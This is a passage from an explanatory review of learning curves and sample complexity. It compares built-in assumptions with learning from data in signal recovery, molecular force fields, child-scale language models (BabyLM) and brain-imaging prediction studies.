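The linear layer can represent the Wiener filter exactly, so nearly all of its excess error is estimation error. The least-squares formula used for model B, with 32 inputs and a floor of 1.743, gives 1.80 at 1,000 examples and 1.75 at 10,000, close to the measured values. The convolutional network had to learn from the data that the best recovery is linear, and with 10,000 examples it still did worse than the linear layer with 1,000.

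These figures are better than a typical training run would give. Many runs got stuck at poor solutions, so Dagès and colleagues trained each network 50 times at each learning rate and reported the median of the ten runs that did best on validation data.

The second task was to find the radius and center of a gray disk in a blurred, noisy image of 201 by 201 pixels. The explicit model, Pointflow, lets random points drift along the brightness gradients until they circle the edge of the disk, then calculates the radius and center from their paths. Its average squared error was 0.66. VGG, a standard image-recognition network, had an error of 7.6 when trained from scratch on 1,000 images, 1.2 on 10,000 and 0.42 on 100,000. Dagès and colleagues concluded that a researcher with fewer than 10,000 examples should prefer the explicit model.

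VGG overtook Pointflow because Pointflow isn't the best possible method for its task, but no network could overtake the Wiener filter, which is the best possible for its own. Dagès and colleagues also generated the data in both tasks to fit the explicit methods, which gave those methods an advantage. An explicit model of real data is usually somewhat wrong, which leaves an error that more data can't remove, so a network might catch up with fewer examples.

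The study also casts doubt on a rule of thumb that a network needs at least 10 to 50 examples per parameter. VGG has more than 100 million weights, so by this rule it would need over a billion images, but it beat Pointflow when trained on 100,000.

### Symmetry in models of atomic forces

Most scientific models include less knowledge than the Wiener filter, but they may include one fact known to hold for the data. When a molecule rotates, the force on each atom rotates with it and the energy stays the same. A network built to obey this rule is called equivariant. An unconstrained network can represent the same forces but has to learn the rule from examples.

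Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network to predict the energies and forces of molecules, using up to 34 million examples. They fitted a power law with a floor to the errors and found floors close to zero for all four. The rates differed greatly:

| Network | Built-in symmetry | Rate for data | Data needed to halve the error | Computing needed to halve the error |
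|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | None | 0.31 | 9.4 times | about 130 times |
| EGNN | Rotation, using simple vectors | 0.39 | 5.9 times | about 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Rotation, using distances and angles | 0.50 | 4 times | about 15 times |
| eSEN | Rotation, using more detailed geometric features | 0.75 | 2.5 times | about 6 times |

The rates for data apply when the amount of data, not the size of the network, limits accuracy. Ten times as much data cuts eSEN's error by 82 percent and the unconstrained network's by 51 percent, so eSEN's advantage grows with the dataset.

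Many researchers expected the opposite. Rich Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" argues that built-in knowledge tends to do worse in the long run, because large models learn the same structure from data. Brehmer and colleagues reported in 2025 that unconstrained networks trained on randomly rotated copies of the data can match equivariant ones, given enough computing power. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note that the same study found that equivariant networks learn faster from additional data. The two teams disagree about which kind of network gains more from being larger, but their tasks are not directly comparable.

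Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tested two substitutes for built-in symmetry: randomly rotating the training data, and penalizing predictions that violate the symmetry, which is a soft version of the assumption. They trained the unconstrained network on 1 percent of the data for 100 passes, and it eventually overfitted unless the data were rotated. Rotation let it improve at the same rate as on fresh data, but the gap to eSEN kept widening. The penalty slightly increased how fast the network improved with more data, but not with more computing.

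The four networks differ in more than their symmetry, so other design choices could explain part of the gap. But eSEN's rate for computing also improved when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh only increased the detail of its geometric features, which supports their explanation. The networks were small enough to train on a single graphics processor, so the results don't show what happens at industrial scale. No theory yet explains such large differences, since rotations are only three of the many ways a molecule's atoms can move.

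The unconstrained network's learning curve improves steadily, so a researcher who saw only that curve would correctly conclude that the network needs more data. But halving the error would take more than nine times as much data.

### Learning language from what a child hears

Slow learning adds expense for an engineer, but in a theory of how people learn, the amount of data can be part of the hypothesis. A child learns a language from fewer than 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) estimates that large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. A model that needs so much text may predict sentences very well and still be a wrong account of how children learn.

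Linguists have argued about this since the 1960s. In the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, Noam Chomsky reasoned that the sentences a child hears are compatible with many grammars, yet all children settle on the right one. He concluded that children must have an inborn bias toward certain kinds of grammar. In terms of sample complexity, he was claiming that a learner without this bias would need more sentences than a child hears.

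Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested the claim on four grammatical skills that linguists often cite:

- Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word can't refer into, which is why "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is wrong.
- Question formation means moving the right verb to the front, as in "Is the man who is tall happy?"
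- Binding determines whom a word like "herself" refers to.
- "Wanna" can replace "want to" in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

They trained networks with the same design as GPT-2, an early language model, on text that resembles what children hear and read. They estimate that a child hears between 10 and 50 million words by age five. The score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the network gives the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one, so guessing gives 50 percent. The last column shows the original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of mostly written text, or several billion words.

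| Skill | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million | Original GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 67.9 | 78.9 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Question formation | 55.0 | 53.3 | 54.1 | 51.9 | 78.7 |
| Binding | 53.4 | 57.3 | 62.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| Wanna | 64.9 | 61.5 | 75.2 | 92.1 | 43.6 |

Accuracy on question formation stays close to chance as the training data grows from 10 to 100 million words. The original GPT-2 does much better with the same design, so this plateau is not a limit of the design. GPT-5.4, a far larger and newer model, scores above 90 percent on every part of the test. By the usual criterion for a wrong hypothesis, the small networks have too little data. They still fail as models of a child, because children aged about four and a half to six form such questions correctly about 80 percent of the time.

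Children also learn binding faster than the network. Their accuracy rises from 57.5 percent at about four to 89.4 percent at about six, while the network reaches 73.1 percent after 100 million words. These comparisons are rough, because children in such studies act out or produce sentences, while the networks are tested only by comparing the probabilities they assign to sentences.

The results also count against the strongest version of Chomsky's argument. Yang and colleagues removed from the training text the sentences that directly demonstrate the rules for these skills. Networks trained on just 10 million words of the remaining text still scored above chance in all four areas, though only slightly for binding and question formation.

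The original GPT-2 did badly on "wanna" despite training on billions of words, probably because the word is rare in written text. *Different Corpora, Different Skills* (2026) found a similar effect with 10 million words. Networks trained on child-oriented text scored 7 to 8 points higher on grammar than those trained on the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, but 17 to 22 points lower on tracking which objects are in which box. A network's sample complexity for a skill therefore depends on the kind of text it is trained on.

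### Results from the BabyLM competition

Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM Challenge have competed to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compared the challenge's results with those of related studies. On BLiMP, a grammar test of 67,000 sentence pairs, the best network scored 81 percent with 10 million words and 86 percent with 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 percent. If each tenfold increase in data kept cutting the error by the same proportion, reaching 90 percent would take about 1.3 billion words, although two points are too few for a reliable forecast. They also found that most skills near chance at 10 million words, including question formation, were still near chance at 100 million.

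Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, measured separate skills as networks trained. Grammar improved steadily. The networks' ability to form the past tense of invented words did not improve until they had read 10 to 50 million words. Their ability to track objects in boxes got worse before it got better. The networks went through the same text up to ten times, so only the first pass measures the effect of new words, and the rest of each curve is a training curve.

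In the 100-million-word division, no entry in 2025 beat the previous year's winning design, which the organizers used as a baseline. The 2026 round added Dutch and Chinese. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best grammar scores on the official leaderboard in early May were 80.75 percent for English, 81.70 for Dutch and 78.60 for Chinese.

Scores for other skills are much lower. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports results from July for the 10-million-word division. The official GPT-2 baseline scored 65.2 percent on grammar and 50.6 percent on a test of basic world knowledge, where guessing gives 50 percent. It scored 19.1 percent on tracking objects in boxes, also about chance, since the 2025 version of that test offers five answers. The network that *Looped GPT-BERT* introduces has a tenth as many weights and scored higher on grammar, at 71.2 percent, but no better on the other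 two tests.

Children may learn faster because they also see the world and talk with other people. So far, the competition offers little support for this explanation. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no entry trained with images beat the baselines, and no entry that learned from a larger model's feedback beat the networks trained only on text. These results may reflect the methods more than how children learn, since Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the image data supplied by the organizers limited the networks' performance.

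### Whether data or pretraining can replace an inborn bias

Some researchers believe that large language models have already refuted Chomsky's argument, because these models learn grammar without built-in rules for it. Bazin and colleagues disagree, because the models that do well have seen far more text than any child. According to BabyLM's website, Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, saw more than 10,000 words in training for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

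Bazin and colleagues also reject the opposite conclusion, that the failures at 100 million words prove the need for an inborn grammar. The failures show the sample complexity of particular learners, and another learner without a built-in grammar might need much less data. The choice of learner already makes a large difference, even between designs that contain no rules of grammar. With 100 million words, a network with the GPT-2 design scores 75 percent on BLiMP, and GPT-BERT, which also learns to fill in missing words, scores 86 percent.

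Another reply is that it is unfair to compare children with networks that start from random weights, because a child doesn't start from scratch. On this view, pretraining (training on other data before the task itself) could stand in for whatever evolution has built into the brain. Pretraining does change how fast a network learns a new task. Dagès and colleagues trained VGG on images of disks, starting either from scratch or from weights learned on ordinary photographs. With 100 images, the error was 215 from scratch and 69 with pretraining. With 10,000 images, the pretrained network did worse, with an error of 2.9 compared with 1.2, though each figure comes from a single run.

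The examples used in pretraining still count as data. An engineer with 100 images of disks can ignore them because somebody else has already collected them, but a theory of language learning has to explain where a child would get the equivalent. Pretraining a model on a billion words of English would only hide the child's lack of data.

Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by briefly pretraining a network on sequences of nested brackets before showing it any English. The brackets contain no words but have a layered structure like that of sentences. They also tested a network that gives most weight to recent words early in training, to imitate a young child's limited memory, and one that receives each sentence's grammatical structure during training. With 10 million words, the last two improved scores on general grammar tests. On the four disputed skills, the gains were smaller and uneven.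 Grammatical structure helped with binding and question formation, and the combination of brackets and limited memory helped with islands.

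## Brain data: have simple models failed, or complex ones lacked examples?

Neuroscientists often fit a linear model and a more flexible one to the same brain data and find that the two predict about equally well. The linear model may be close to the truth, or the flexible one may predict better if given more examples. Learning curves can help distinguish these cases, but few studies in the field report them. The main exceptions are the studies of people's traits that Ivanova and colleagues mention.

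### Linear and nonlinear models on up to 8,000 people

UK Biobank collects health data and brain scans from British volunteers. Schulz, Yeo and colleagues (2020), in *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images*, used scans of 9,300 volunteers to compare how well linear models, kernel models and neural networks sort people into ten groups by sex and age. They measured a learning curve for each model, which they call its empirical sample complexity, using training sets of 100 to 8,000 people. At each size they repeated the analysis on 20 random splits of the data, retuning the models each time and testing them on 650 held-out people.

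As a control, they ran the same analysis on the MNIST digits and on Fashion, a set of small pictures of ten types of clothing. The table gives the percent accuracy of one linear model (logistic regression) and one kernel model. For the brain scans, the inputs are 164 summary measures, such as brain region volumes.

| Data | Model | 100 examples | 1,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Linear | 71.6 | 86.3 | 89.8 |
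| MNIST | Kernel | 72.6 | 88.2 | 93.9 |
| Fashion | Linear | 69.3 | 79.6 | 83.9 |
| Fashion | Kernel | 69.5 | 80.6 | 86.4 |
| Brain scans | Linear | 26.0 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| Brain scans | Kernel | 24.9 | 32.1 | 37.4 |

On the digits, the kernel models did better than the linear ones from about 1,000 images. With 8,000 images, even the weakest of the three kernel models was 4.03 points ahead of the best linear one. On the clothing pictures, the gap appeared at about 4,000 images and reached 1.76 points. Convolutional networks beat the best kernel model by about three points on both collections.

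No kind of model outperformed the others on the brain scans at any sample size, and none of the curves leveled off. The linear model gained about 1.7 points for each doubling of the data, both below and above 1,000 people, whereas on MNIST its gain per doubling fell from 4.4 points to 1.2. Schulz and colleagues found much the same pattern when they used functional scans (which track brain activity) or single slices through the brain, and when they predicted other targets such as fluid intelligence and household income.

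### Which explanations the curves exclude

Schulz and colleagues offer several explanations for the tie and say that they can't decide between them:

| Explanation | Excluded by the curves? | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The scans hold little nonlinear information about these traits | No | The models stay level however large the sample |
| Noise in the scans hides the nonlinear patterns | No | A gap opens when the scans are cleaner |
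| The nonlinear models need more people | No | A gap opens in larger samples |
| The nonlinear models favor the wrong kind of pattern | No | Another nonlinear model wins on the same scans |

The curves rule out two other explanations. In the forms tested, the scans contain no nonlinear patterns as easy to learn as those in the digits, or the kernel models would have pulled ahead of the linear ones by the time the sample reached 8,000 people. The linear models haven't reached the lowest error they can, because they are still improving. That lowest error is therefore unknown, and nobody can yet compare it with the irreducible error to see whether the linear hypothesis is wrong.

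A small nonlinear advantage could also have gone unnoticed. Accuracy on the brain scans varied by about two points between random splits, which is more than the gap between linear and nonlinear models on the clothing pictures. A useful control would be to add nonlinear effects of known size to the real data and see how large they must be before a kernel model outperforms a linear one.

To test the role of noise, Schulz and colleagues reduced each MNIST image to eight numbers and added random noise to them. With enough noise, the kernel models no longer outperformed the simpler ones and the learning curves no longer leveled off, just as with the brain scans. Noise can therefore produce this pattern, though other causes might too.

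Noise in the inputs weakens nonlinear patterns more than linear ones. Suppose a trait depends on a normally distributed brain measure both directly and through its square. If the scanner adds noise with the same variance as the measure, the best prediction from the noisy measurement keeps half of the variance that the measure explains, but only a quarter of the variance that its square explains. If the noise has nine times the variance, it keeps a tenth and a hundredth. Cleaner scans would recover the lost part, but more people would not, because the best possible predictor from the noisy measurement is nearly linear. A linear model can therefore predict about as well as possible from noisy scans even when the trait depends nonlinearly on the brain measure.

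Noise in measuring a trait lowers the maximum accuracy of every model. If a test score has a reliability of 0.6, meaning that 60 percent of its variance reflects stable differences between people, no model can explain more than 60 percent of its variance from brain data. *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions* describes learning curves for linear models trained on 250 to 4,450 UK Biobank participants, and reports that the low reliability common in behavioral measures can markedly limit accuracy.

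### Whole scans instead of summary measures

A flexible model did win on other scans from UK Biobank. Peng, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks*, built a convolutional network with 3 million weights, less than a tenth as many as a standard network for such images, and trained it on whole three-dimensional scans. They compared it with a linear model that received only summary measures of brain regions. These are the accuracies for predicting a person's sex, in percent:

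| Training examples | Linear model, training | Linear model, test | Network, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0 | 83.0 | 90.7 |
| 1,036 | 92.2 | 86.2 | 97.7 |
| 4,662 | 89.6 | 87.8 | 98.9 |
| 9,841 | 89.3 | 88.4 | 99.5 |

The linear model's learning curve is much easier to interpret than those of Schulz and colleagues. With 9,841 people, its training and test accuracy are less than a percentage point apart, so its test accuracy would probably level off at about 89 percent. The network reaches 99.5 percent, so nearly all of the linear model's errors are avoidable. The hypothesis behind the linear model is therefore wrong, and data from more people would not be enough to remove those errors.

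However, that hypothesis is true only if the summary measures contain the information that matters and a weighted sum of them is enough. The network differs from the linear model in both its inputs and its model class, so its better performance can't show which condition fails.

Schulz and colleagues made the missing comparison while revising their paper. They trained Peng's network and a linear model on their own 8,000 people, and gave the linear model information from the whole scan too, compressed to 1,024 numbers. The linear model identified sex with 98.0 percent accuracy and the network with 98.9 percent. Most of the gap in Peng's comparison therefore seems to come from the inputs, although the two teams used different samples and may have prepared the scans differently. The network still made about half as many errors as the linear model, but the confidence intervals overlap.

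The two teams disagree about predicting age. Peng and colleagues found that the network beat linear models, including ones of the whole scan, at every training size from 50 to 12,949 people. Schulz and colleagues found that the same network and a linear model each explained 61 percent of the variance in age. But in Peng's study, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with true age after training on only 2,590 people, which corresponds to about 78 percent of the variance, and the spread of ages was the same in both studies. Schulz and colleagues may have prepared the scans differently or trained the network less well, so their result is weak evidence that a linear model is enough for age.

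The network's accuracy depended heavily on how Peng and colleagues trained it. With 2,072 people, its average error was 3.67 years under plain training, but 2.82 years when they randomly shifted and mirrored the scans and switched off part of the network at random during training. They cite an error of 3.5 years for a linear regression on 2,679 people, so the network could have done worse or better than a linear model depending on its training.

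The network's learning curve may be starting to flatten. Its error fell from 2.76 to 2.28 years as the sample grew from 2,590 to 5,180 people, but only to 2.14 years with 12,949. Peng and colleagues found no conclusive sign that the curve had leveled off.

### More people, or pretrained networks

Schulz, Bzdok and colleagues (2024) project in *Performance reserves in brain-imaging-based phenotype prediction* that increasing the sample from 1,000 to 1 million people would make predictions of cognitive and mental health traits three to nine times as good, but still poor. Extending a learning curve that far is risky. Combining several types of scan often helped as much as doubling the number of people.

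Pretraining on other people's scans is another way to make up for a small sample, and it often works for scans of brain structure. *GenFAR* (2026) describes features that a network learned from 49,246 scans. With training sets of 100 to 4,000 people, models built on these features generally predicted better than networks trained directly on the task. For four targets, including age, the ranking depended on sample size. Direct training predicted better with the full dataset but worse once the training set became small enough.

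The inputs again explain part of the difference. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural MRI Foundation Models for Brain Age Regression*, Encin, Gilmore and colleagues compared four pretrained networks with models that used only the thickness and surface area of the cortex. In several cases, an untrained network matched or beat the models based on these measures. The untrained network had learned nothing about brains, so any advantage probably came from using the whole scan as input. None of the models detected early Parkinson's disease better than chance.

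Pretraining has helped less with functional scans. The usual baseline is a linear model of functional connectivity, the correlations between the activity of pairs of brain regions. Lane, Tripathy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps*, tested pretrained networks on diagnosis, age and sex, using datasets of 400 to 900 people. No network was clearly the best, and none easily beat the baseline. The networks did better at recognizing what a person was doing or seeing, a task with tens of thousands of examples. In the networks Lane and colleagues trained themselves, performance improved with more pretraining data as a power law. The gains carried over only weakly to scans from a different dataset, and beyond a certain size larger networks did not help.

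A correlation multiplies the signals of two regions, so a linear model of correlations is already a nonlinear model of the recorded activity. When this baseline beats more complex models, the result suggests that researchers chose a good transformation of the signal before fitting anything, but it is little evidence about whether the brain is linear.

Marraffini, Mahuas and colleagues (2026), in *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot*, found a wider gap. They predicted cognitive test scores using three pretrained networks that take recorded brain activity as input. The best correlation was 0.18 in one dataset and 0.03 in another, compared with 0.31 to 0.39 for the baseline. A network with 650 million weights did worse than its 111-million-weight version, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the failure.

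Marraffini and colleagues blame the pretraining goal. The networks mostly learned to reconstruct hidden parts of the signal, and much of the signal's variation comes from heartbeat, breathing, head movement and scanner drift. When they retrained one network with a goal designed to preserve patterns among groups of three regions, it caught up with the baseline. The network could therefore represent the relevant information, but its original training had not taught it to. This is a failure of the learner, and more scans or a larger network might not have fixed it.

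### Predicting how the brain responds to stories

In the studies of traits, each person is one example. Other researchers predict one person's brain activity from moment to moment, as Sahani and Linden did for single neurons, so they can extend the learning curve by recording the same person for longer.

LeBel, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*, scanned eight people while each listened to about six hours of spoken stories. They represented each word as 985 numbers, based on which words tend to occur together in English text. They used a linear model with a penalty on large weights to predict the activity in each voxel, a cube of brain tissue 2.6 millimeters wide. As they added stories to the training set, average accuracy rose and then appeared to level off in all eight people.

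Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, again fitted linear models, using features from inside a language model. Accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of the number of stories, by 122 percent for each tenfold increase. They had about 20 hours of recordings per person.

Side by side, these results look like a clear case of the test, in which the word-based features are a wrong hypothesis and the language model's features only need more data. The explanation is plausible. The word-based features give a word the same 985 numbers in every sentence, whereas a language model's internal activity also reflects the words that came before. But the two curves differ in too many ways to establish it:

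| | LeBel and colleagues | Antonello and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 985 fixed numbers per word | 768 numbers that depend on context |
| People | 8 | 3 |
| Training stories | At most 26 | About 95 |
| Score | Average correlation over all voxels | Percentage change in average performance over all cortical voxels |
| Repeats of the test stories | 5 | 5 or 10 |

The most serious difference is the number of stories. A logarithmic curve also seems to flatten on a linear axis, since the gain from 1 to 5 stories is about nine times the gain from 21 to 25. The apparent plateau may therefore be part of a curve that is still rising. LeBel and colleagues also recorded three of their participants for longer, and they note that a separate study of this larger dataset found roughly logarithmic growth.

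The scores aren't directly comparable either. Both teams averaged the responses to repeated test stories, and the highest possible score rises with the number of repeats. If the noise in one response has eight times the variance of the signal, a perfect model's predictions have a correlation of 0.62 with the average of five responses and 0.75 with the average of ten. Averaging over all voxels also lowers the scores, because many voxels don't respond to the meaning of language.

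A proper test would fit both sets of features to the same people, using up to 95 stories, and compare the scores with the noise ceiling in the same voxels. If the word-based curve leveled off below the ceiling while the other curve rose above the word-based one, the word-based features would be a wrong hypothesis.

Antonello and colleagues compared their best models with the noise ceiling. In parts of the auditory cortex and in the precuneus, a region on the inner surface of the brain, the predictions were close to the ceiling, so neither more data nor better features would improve them much. In the angular gyrus, which researchers associate with the meaning of language, the predictions were well below the ceiling.

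They also found that performance improved by about 4.4 percent for each tenfold increase in the size of the language model, but only up to about 30 billion weights. They suspect that it then plateaued because there was too little brain data. Larger language models produce more numbers for each moment, and the linear model needs a separate weight for each number at each of four time delays. With OPT-30B, which has 30 billion weights, the linear model needs 28,672 weights per voxel. With the 66-billion-weight version it needs 36,864, which is more than the roughly 33,000 time points in the recordings. In one person, they found that extra stories helped more when the language model was larger, which supports this explanation. A language model that describes the stories better can therefore predict the brain worse when there are too few recordings.

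### Vision, and tuning the features themselves

Matsuyama, Sasaki and Nishimoto (2023), in *Applicability of scaling laws to vision encoding models*, found a similar curve for vision, using brain scans of eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 images. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training examples, up to 8,779, in both lower and higher visual regions. Accuracy did not rise steadily with model size across the six vision models tested, but it did within one family of models, so a model's design and training data probably matter too.

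These logarithmic curves must eventually level off, because a correlation can't rise above the noise ceiling. The fits don't show where that will happen, or whether the model will reach the ceiling or level off below it.

Most of these studies use brain data only to fit linear weights to fixed features. Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026), in *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG*, also used it to change the features. They fine-tuned a speech model on fMRI scans of three people who had each listened to about 100 stories. They then kept the model fixed and used its internal activity to predict recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain in nine other people, patients who had listened to a 30-minute podcast.

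Accuracy on the electrodes rose with the logarithm of the number of stories used for tuning. Of the 219 electrodes that the original speech model already predicted reasonably well, 176 showed this trend. On functional scans, the tuned models also improved faster than the original as the amount of data grew. A plateau with fixed features may therefore show only that those features are inadequate, since the same network might keep improving if the researcher also tunes it.

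Tuning on data from other people and another recording method improved the electrode predictions slightly, reducing the power of the prediction errors by 1.16 percent for slow fluctuations and 0.6 percent for faster ones. Vaidya and colleagues suggest that the transfer works because the electrode signal they predicted is closely related to the changes in blood flow that functional scans measure. Surgeons usually remove such electrodes within a few days, so scans of healthy volunteers may be the easier way to get more data.
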